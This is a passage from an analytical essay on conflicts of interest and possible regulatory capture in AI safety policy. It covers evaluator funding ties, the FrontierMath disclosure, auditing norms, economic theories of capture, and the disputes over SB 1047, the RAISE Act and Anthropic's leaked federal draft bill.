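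That worry arises because METR needs the consent of the companies it examines, not because of Moskovitz's shares. It would also apply to an evaluator that had no donors in common with any lab. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Two earlier cases

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about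 the funding.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that this was a mistake. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That result did not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power.

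The harm was that many people missed Epoch's disclosure at first and interpreted a striking result without knowing that the company reporting it had paid for the test and had access to many of the answers. Nobody showed that the money had distorted the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists paid work for outside organisations, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

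The second case concerned Gray Swan, a start-up that stood to sell evaluations. One of its founders, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated advocacy group co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. Gray Swan, which sells tools to test and protect AI models, launched that July. The news site Pirate Wires pointed out that Hendrycks could profit from a bill his own organisation was promoting.

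Hendrycks had a direct tie because he owned part of Gray Swan, a company that could have gained customers from the bill. He soon announced that he would give up his stake, which dealt with the main financial conflict two months before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He had warned about catastrophic AI risk for years before Gray Swan existed, so his earlier shareholding doesn't show that he supported audits for the money. But he could have avoided the episode by choosing between the company and the bill before either became public. Another Gray Swan founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, which gave Gray Swan a close tie to a lab whose models it might test.

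### How financial auditors handle the same problem

A company listed on an American stock exchange hires and pays the accountants who check its books. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not regard an auditor as independent if the firm, anyone on the audit team or their immediate family has a direct investment in the client, or a material indirect one. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, also bars auditors from selling their clients most other services. The lead partner must be replaced after five years. A firm generally cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit within the past year. A public oversight board inspects the audit firms.

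METR is stricter than accountants about pay, since it takes none from the labs. Its donors' shares would probably not break the SEC's rule, which covers what auditors themselves own. Its staff's friendships with people at the labs might be a bigger problem. In 2016 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audit partners. One had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had become too friendly with a client's finance chief. Gyges's suggestion that accountants' rules would require some METR staff to step aside is therefore plausible, though it would depend on who was assigned to which lab. Reuters' account of the Anthropic agreement mentions no waiting period before the company could hire one of the six embedded staff.

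Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Fees would make evaluators less dependent on a few rich donors, some of whom own lab shares, but would also give the labs another way to punish evaluators for critical reports.

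Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both work inside the companies they assess, but their powers are very different. A bank cannot choose its supervisors or send them away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Senior bank examiners in the United States must also wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can decline to renew its access.

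Financial auditors also worry about losing clients, but a listed company that dismisses its auditor must hire another one and disclose the change. A legal duty to be audited, like the one Illinois has adopted, could have a similar effect on AI labs. A lab might still look for a lenient auditor, but it could not respond to a harsh report by refusing all audits.

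## How could these ties turn safety advice into rules that favour the leading companies?

A law that makes AI developers pay for audits would cost the largest labs very little but could be a serious expense for a small one. It might also make the public safer. Critics fear that people with ties to the leading labs will recommend rules that help those labs even when the public gains little.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a rule as regulatory capture only if it is bad and industry influence produced it. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think capture had happened yet in the United States. The experts worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect the leading companies, and only three discussed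 companies using AI policy to affect competition.

Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The study covered only influence by companies. Safety funders and their grantees could use the same methods, but the study provides no evidence of how often they do.

### Why companies sometimes want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry could ask the government for cash instead, but cash attracts new firms that claim a share of it, while limits on entry keep them out. His examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

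Rules that favour leading companies often have a respectable purpose. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, while allowing 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Unlike road damage, the railways' interests can explain that difference.

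Stigler's account fits AI only if a rule limits who may build or sell advanced models and the leading labs have enough political power to obtain it. Stigler also expected industries to seek rules against substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. The AI equivalent might be a rule against models that anyone can download and run, since these compete with the models that labs charge for.

Even a powerful industry rarely gets exactly what it wants, because politicians also listen to small firms. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers would be a similar concession to small firms.

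Many economists think Stigler went too far. An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication from a research centre named after him, lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman kept his insight but made the rule less absolute. Peltzman accepts that a regulation can improve health or safety and still reduce competition, because large firms cope better with high fixed costs. For example, requirements to prove that new drugs are safe and effective burden small innovators most, and the Dodd–Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business.

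Technology companies may be less likely than other industries to seek rules that favour them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that they have rarely lobbied for protection from competitors in recent decades. It adds that many other groups would try to sway an AI regulator, including some whose business AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

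Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, was surprised that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because the closures remove their legal competition.

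In Bruce Yandle's theory of "Baptists and bootleggers", one group supports a rule on moral grounds and another because it profits from the rule. In AI policy, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the leading labs the bootleggers. This kind of alliance could form without any ties between the two groups, but ties make the roles harder to separate. A donor who fears AI and owns Anthropic shares fits both. The theory doesn't settle whether a rule is good, since the moral case for it may be right. It also applies only where the labs want the rule, which has to be checked for each bill.

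### What a $10 million rule would cost each company

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Yandle's oldest example is a Magna Carta provision that required all cloth woven in the kingdom to match the dimensions London's weavers already used.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large AI companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they would avoid new spending while their competitors had to catch up. Other interviewees worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were already setting the agenda for regulation. An adviser could unintentionally help the leading companies by treating their current practices as the sensible starting point for rules.

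Suppose a law requires safety tests, reports and a yearly audit, and complying costs every developer $10 million a year. The table shows the share of revenue four companies would spend on compliance, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | Nothing |
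| $499 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The exemption protects the smallest company, for which 10% of revenue might be more than its whole profit. It doesn't help the company at $600 million, which is much more likely than the smallest company to become a serious competitor. That company pays about 108 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does. The exemption also gives the company at $499 million a reason to stop growing. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million of revenue to recover the cost of crossing the threshold.

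A charge that rises with revenue would avoid most of this. At 0.1% of revenue, for instance, the leader would pay $65 million and the company with $600 million in revenue would pay $600,000. But according to Yandle, regulators tend to prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

Compliance costs may matter less at the frontier than this example suggests. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Adding $10 million to such a run raises its cost by 1%, which Google, one of the leaders' strongest competitors, could easily afford. Another interviewee thought AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason now applies much less, at least to Anthropic.

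Waiting for approval could hurt a newcomer more than the cost of the paperwork. If a regulator takes six months to approve a new model, an established lab can keep selling its old one. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $120 million while it waited.

### Raji and Levine on licensing

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that only some companies would be able to cope with licensing. She said it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further", and worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help to keep companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic ahead.

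Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the leading companies. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because they build less dangerous systems and would not have to comply. If he was right, licensing would have reduced the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed with him.

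Raji and Levine seem to have had different competitors in mind. Levine was thinking of companies that build smaller systems and stay below the threshold, like the one with $100 million of revenue in the example. Raji's objection is strongest for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, like the one with $600 million. The same law could help the smaller companies and hurt those trying to catch up, and which effect is larger depends on how legislators write the law.

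| Design choice | Version that makes Raji right | Version that makes Levine right |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer, or all those above a low threshold | Only developers of the most capable models |
| What they must do | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Test models and report the results |
| What it costs | The same for every company | More for larger companies |
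| Where the standard comes from | What the leading labs already do | An outside body that may demand more of them |
| How the threshold changes | It stays fixed while computing gets cheaper | It moves up with the frontier |

The last choice is easy to overlook. A law might cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. At first only a few rich companies could afford to train one. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies would cross the same threshold. The law could then have the effect Raji feared, even if it first worked as Levine described.

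Some supporters of licensing want it to keep companies out. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a licensing proposal intended to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and stressed that it was not a RAND report. If every additional developer makes a catastrophe more likely, limiting their number could serve the public even though it also protects incumbents. A limit that served the public would not be capture by Wei and colleagues' definition. Someone who considers the catastrophe far-fetched, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian does, will see only a rule that protects incumbents.

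The labs also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". An adviser who wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to recommend licensing.

### Borrowed information and a shared outlook

Legislators who know little about AI have to ask people who know more, many of whom work for the companies that the rules would bind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this reliance, AI's fast pace and its concentration of money make AI especially prone to capture. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of company influence in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating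 military strategy with generals who produce all the statistics.

Safety experts with friends at a lab could unintentionally pass on the lab's view of the facts. Suppose a think tank analyst wants to propose a mandatory test for whether a model can help make biological weapons. She asks a former colleague at Anthropic how such tests work, and he honestly describes the one his team runs. She writes that test into her proposal, and Congress treats the proposal as independent advice. Anthropic benefits if the test is cheaper for it than for its competitors, or if she would have found a stricter one elsewhere. A reviewer with no connection to Anthropic might catch the problem, but such reviewers are scarce.

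James Kwak, who studied financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, describes a less tangible route in the *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013). He calls it cultural capture, in which regulators make the decisions an industry wants without being corrupted. According to ProMarket's summary, Kwak thinks regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have high status, or are social acquaintances.

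Kwak's account fits the safety network better than Stigler's. Many of its members share effective altruism's ideas, admire technical talent, and have worked or lived with people at the labs. A grantmaker who knows and trusts Anthropic's founders might find it natural to let labs write their own safety plans, which would spare Anthropic from stricter demands. Wei and colleagues' interviewees partly supported this idea. In seven interviews, experts worried about the influence of status, such as a politician's wish to be close to a famous chief executive. But none suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry as Kwak thinks they did with finance.

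In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove. Any regulatory decision has several possible causes, and there is almost no data on regulators' social lives. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles about large AI events for signs of company influence. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Their method has a similar limit, because news articles can show companies lobbying in public but seldom include conversations between friends.

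Kwak also found it hard to tell cultural capture from plain ideology, and this is even harder in AI policy because lab staff and safety advocates share beliefs. Friendship with lab staff could make an adviser stricter, for instance if the staff confided that their safety tests were worse than the company admitted.

### Whom donors choose to fund

A donor can affect which advice reaches Congress without changing anyone's mind. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Companies can put academics who already share their views on advisory boards, endow their professorships or pay for their time away from teaching.

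Suppose that half of all AI policy researchers want the government to test frontier models and the other half want it to break up the largest AI companies. A donor pays for 20 jobs in Washington and gives 18 of them to researchers who want testing. Congress then hears from nine times as many supporters of testing as supporters of breakups, although all 20 researchers are sincere and would pass any check for bribery.

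A donor's choice of grantees favours the labs only if it follows the labs' interests and not just a concern about catastrophe. A donor who cares only about catastrophe might also fund people who want to stop frontier development, which would badly hurt Anthropic's share price. Levine told Politico that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophic risk. Testing for selection requires comparing the people a donor funds with equally qualified people it turned down, because checking each grantee's honesty would not reveal it.

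Critics of the safety network have ties to the labs too. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about a small circle of people at a conference on fairness in AI who were all very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

Medicine has much better data on funding and findings. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions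 (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding who receives the treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. The sponsors may have chosen questions that suited their products, or paid mainly for studies they expected to succeed.

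More recent figures suggest the same, though less conclusively. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. The comparison includes no trials free of industry funding.

A drug company that pays for research on its own product always wants the product to look good. OpenAI's payment for the FrontierMath benchmark was fairly similar, so the medical evidence is a reason to be wary of evaluations that labs pay for. A Coefficient Giving grant to a think tank is a much weaker parallel. Most of the money comes from a foundation whose founders put at most 0.8% of Anthropic into a nonprofit, and it is often unclear which rule would make that stake more valuable. Policy advice is also harder to classify as favourable or unfavourable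 than a drug trial. The Cochrane figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a donor's shares influence a grantee's policy papers.

### Hoped-for grants and jobs

A group that has never received money from anyone at Anthropic may still hold back from criticising the company if it hopes for a grant. Many groups could hope for one, because Anthropic's founders have pledged more than $100 billion to charity. Suppose the director of a small safety group is considering a harsh paper on Anthropic's latest risk report, and thinks publishing it would lower her chance of a $1 million grant from Anthropic employees by ten percentage points. The paper would then cost the group $100,000 in expected income. She may publish it anyway, or decide that her staff's time is better spent scrutinising OpenAI.

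The director could stay silent even if the employees never threatened her or knew about the paper. Some of them might be glad to fund critics of their employer, but she cannot be sure of that. Her silence would affect policy only if the paper contained something that others had missed and that legislators would have acted on.

Self-censorship is very hard to detect because it rarely leaves a record. In a rare exception, METR and Redwood admitted that worries about future access influenced their report on OpenAI. A survey could ask policy staff whether they have dropped a criticism for fear of losing money, but those with a lot to hide would have little reason to answer honestly.

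The hope of a job could have the same effect. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules. Another compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s and thought that few credible AI policy experts had no ties to industry and would also refuse to work for it after a government post. Two others did not yet consider moves from government to industry a major problem.

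Evidence from financial regulation mostly points the other way. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. While at the SEC, they would have had reason to be lenient if they wanted to please future employers, but tough if they wanted to show off their skill.

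In cases involving damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms won more money than their colleagues. They were no more or less likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the company's chief executive. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation won 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to a criminal prosecution, and they were 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. Abler lawyers might both win more and get better offers, but the results did not change after allowing for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

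*Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, the published version of the study, reports exceptions, with some signs of leniency when the SEC's lawyers were based in Washington and when the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers. The study also covers only cases that the SEC had already filed, so it would miss any favour a lawyer did a company by not bringing a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, where he said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, describe the research on SEC staff as inconclusive.

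The main finding may not apply to AI policy. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is tough, so it has little reason to resent a tough recruit. An AI lab bears the cost of strict rules itself, though one that publicly asks for regulation, as Anthropic does, might still prefer to hire someone strict. SEC lawyers can also point to the damages they won, while an adviser who helps to draft a bill has no comparable measure of success to show an employer. The study did not cover rule-making, which is most of what AI policy staff do. The exceptions may be more relevant to these staff, since many work in Washington and Anthropic already employs several former officials.

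## Did the advice follow the companies' interests?

A safety advocate with ties to Anthropic who backs a rule that Anthropic also backs may be serving the company, or may simply think the rule would prevent a catastrophe. Because agreement fits both explanations, disputes in which the company's interest conflicts with safety are better evidence. In those disputes, we would expect people with ties to side with the company if the ties drive their advice, and to break with it and support whatever they believe is safer if conviction does.

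The main difficulty is knowing what was in the company's interest. Its public position is the best available guide, but a company may oppose a profitable rule to protect its reputation, or support a costly one because its founders believe in it.

### Licensing in 2023

In the licensing debate, several people whose employers received Open Philanthropy funding disagreed with Anthropic. Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated his licensing proposal in April 2023. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and Paul Scharre of CNAS also argued for it. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing too. Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June.

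Anthropic had much closer ties than OpenAI to these researchers' funder. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Karnofsky was married to its president, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Good Ventures had no stake in OpenAI. If the researchers had followed the position of the lab closest to their funder, they would have opposed licensing. Matheny's position is the most striking because he joined Anthropic's trust that September, only months after a co-founder of the company had publicly rejected the policy Matheny favoured.

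The researchers clearly broke with Anthropic's stated position, but it is less certain whether they went against its interest. If licensing protects incumbents, as Deborah Raji argued, Anthropic might have profited from the system Clark opposed. But Anthropic was then two years old and much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so it had some reason to fear that the government would pick those companies as the winners.

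The same facts look worse if OpenAI is the company under suspicion. The researchers agreed with Altman, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. But that grant bought no shares, and Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board two years earlier. Alstott also had a safety reason for his proposal, since he wanted fewer organisations to have dangerous models.

### Chip export controls

Controls on selling advanced chips to China are a poor test, because an adviser with ties to Anthropic would favour them whether he cared about its profits or about safety. The controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train models that compete with Claude. Dario Amodei argues that they would also help the United States keep its lead, which would give American labs room to develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

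CSET opened in 2019, and by April 2020 two of its researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, were recommending controls on the equipment used to make chips. Anthropic was not founded until 2021, so they cannot have adopted the policy to please the company. Ben Buchanan, on loan to the White House from CSET, then helped design the controls of October 2022, when Anthropic had no products on sale. Anthropic's letter urging the Trump administration to keep export controls came only in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, and the administration rescinded the rule in question anyway.

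People outside the network also support export controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to put stricter controls into the year-end defence bill. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, so the labs no longer agree on them.

Some of Amodei's newer requests would help Anthropic more directly. On 30 November 2026 he asked for tougher measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Distillation lets others copy some of Claude's abilities cheaply, so a ban would protect Anthropic's sales even if it did little for safety. An adviser with ties to Anthropic who recommended a ban would need to show why the public also needs it.

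### California, New York and Massachusetts

Safety advocates and Anthropic disagreed more clearly over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its co-sponsors included the advocacy arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. They wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that took inadequate precautions. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken that power by "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to its proposed amendments, quoted in the forum thread *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The company argued that catastrophes were still hypothetical and best practices unsettled, so the bill should hold companies responsible for disasters they actually caused.

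Suppose a lab released a model without testing whether it could help make a biological weapon. The sponsors' approach would let the state act as soon as it found out, while Anthropic's would rely mainly on the threat of a penalty after an attack, and that penalty might be more than any company could pay. A commenter in the forum thread wrote that Anthropic's sentence about deterrence "seems particularly concerning".

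Anthropic's interest clearly differed from the sponsors' idea of safety here, and a group funded by Open Philanthropy took the stricter side. But Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, which might have gained customers from the bill's audits, and this complicates the case. OpenAI opposed the bill to the end, while Anthropic softened its position after legislators adopted some of its amendments in August. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

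In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53. The bill required large developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes. Safety advocates also wanted it. Anthropic pointed out that several labs already worked in a similar way, and warned that without a law they might cut back their safety programmes to compete. If that is right, the law benefited both Anthropic and the public by making Anthropic's competitors keep up their safety work, so this case provides almost no evidence of why anyone supported the bill.

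Amodei has since claimed that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. He made the claim in a reply, reproduced by Mowshowitz, to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. The claim is hard to check because most of the bargaining over the bill took place in private.

New York's RAISE Act was closer to a real dispute. The legislature passed it in June 2025, after its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, had taken a good deal of advice from the AI safety community. Clark objected that its key definitions were too broad for companies to know how to comply, and that the state might punish a lab before the lab had a chance to correct a defective safety plan. These are common complaints from regulated companies and may have been fair. Many safety advocates still wanted Governor Kathy Hochul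 to sign the bill as it stood, and some accused Anthropic of misrepresenting it. Anthropic welcomed the narrower version that she approved that December.

The following year, the leading labs took different sides on a Massachusetts bill. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supported the bill's AI safety language, along with Encode and another advocacy group, the Secure AI Project. OpenAI objected and suggested something closer to Illinois's approach. It is therefore too simple to treat the labs as having one interest that advisers either serve or resist.

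### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

The best evidence is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic sent to a few congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October 2026. For months Anthropic had said that Congress should leave state AI laws alone unless it replaced them with something strong. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026) reported that position in June. A year earlier, Amodei had argued in The New York Times against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill’s decade-long state*.

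The draft nevertheless overrode state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It also made it hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describe it, the process would go like this:

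1. An outside evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and reviews the lab and its models. The lab may pay the evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent danger of certain kinds, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours.
3. Commerce may not stop the model itself. It has to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency may act instead.
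4. Commerce must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
5. The judge decides without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the lab, its users and the public.

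Calvin wrote that reading the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. The draft also appeared to stop state courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin thought the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law did.

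Many critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Both overrode some state laws, but the FRONTIER Act set standards for evaluators and gave officials much more power to write detailed rules later. Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding reviews.

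Bullock was milder than Calvin. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier labs had. He liked the draft's requirement that auditors work with a lab continuously and its rules on their access to information. The draft would also have let a court halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz, who was otherwise scathing, considered this a big improvement on earlier proposals.

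A company might want the limits on blocking to protect its sales. One with $65 billion of annual revenue would lose up to $3.75 billion in sales if all its models went offline for three weeks. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Pentagon had already banned the company in February. Bullock therefore saw a respectable reason for weaker powers, which is that a hostile president could abuse stronger ones. But the limits would also have protected Anthropic from justified orders.

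Bores argued that Anthropic had failed to meet its own standard. Its June framework said that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. He considered the draft weaker than the framework and, in places such as reporting deadlines, weaker than existing state laws. He had a stake in the argument because the draft would have overridden much of his own RAISE Act.

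### How people with ties responded to the draft

Several of the critics had ties that might have made them hold back. One of the harshest articles, Shakeel Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), argued that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have outweighed its safety concerns. It appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a month before the stock market listing that was expected to release billions of dollars for safety groups.

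Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the draft would make it harder for a court to stop the development of an AI that threatened everyone. Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's earliest large investors, has donated to the institute. Calvin's group, Encode, had sided with Anthropic over the Massachusetts bill weeks earlier, so it seems to judge Anthropic's positions one at a time.

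These reactions are what the conviction explanation predicts. They don't rule out quieter influence, since a donor's shares may affect which grantees exist, and some organisations with close ties may have kept their doubts to themselves. But some recipients of Anthropic shareholders' money spoke out forcefully, which counts against the view that the money buys silence.

Within days, Anthropic agreed to change part of the bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic had taken the thresholds for death and damage from California law. He defended a meaningful legal test for blocking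 models, but agreed that it must not be so strict that nobody ever used the power. Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

On 30 November Amodei went further, proposing mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and powers to block a model's training or release when its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. He also wanted labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could set stricter ones. Companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm under existing law.

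These proposals would burden Anthropic more than the October draft. It is unclear how much the company was responding to its critics and how much to politics. Democrats had since won both houses of Congress (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026), so a bill that overrode state law had become much harder to pass. Trahan had also announced on 19 November that her own bill would leave stronger state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Some safety experts still thought Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Congressman Greg Casar wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

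### David Sacks and Jack Clark

The best-known version of the capture charge came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems Anthropic was building. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture through fear, and he blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei said that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because many of them were its customers.

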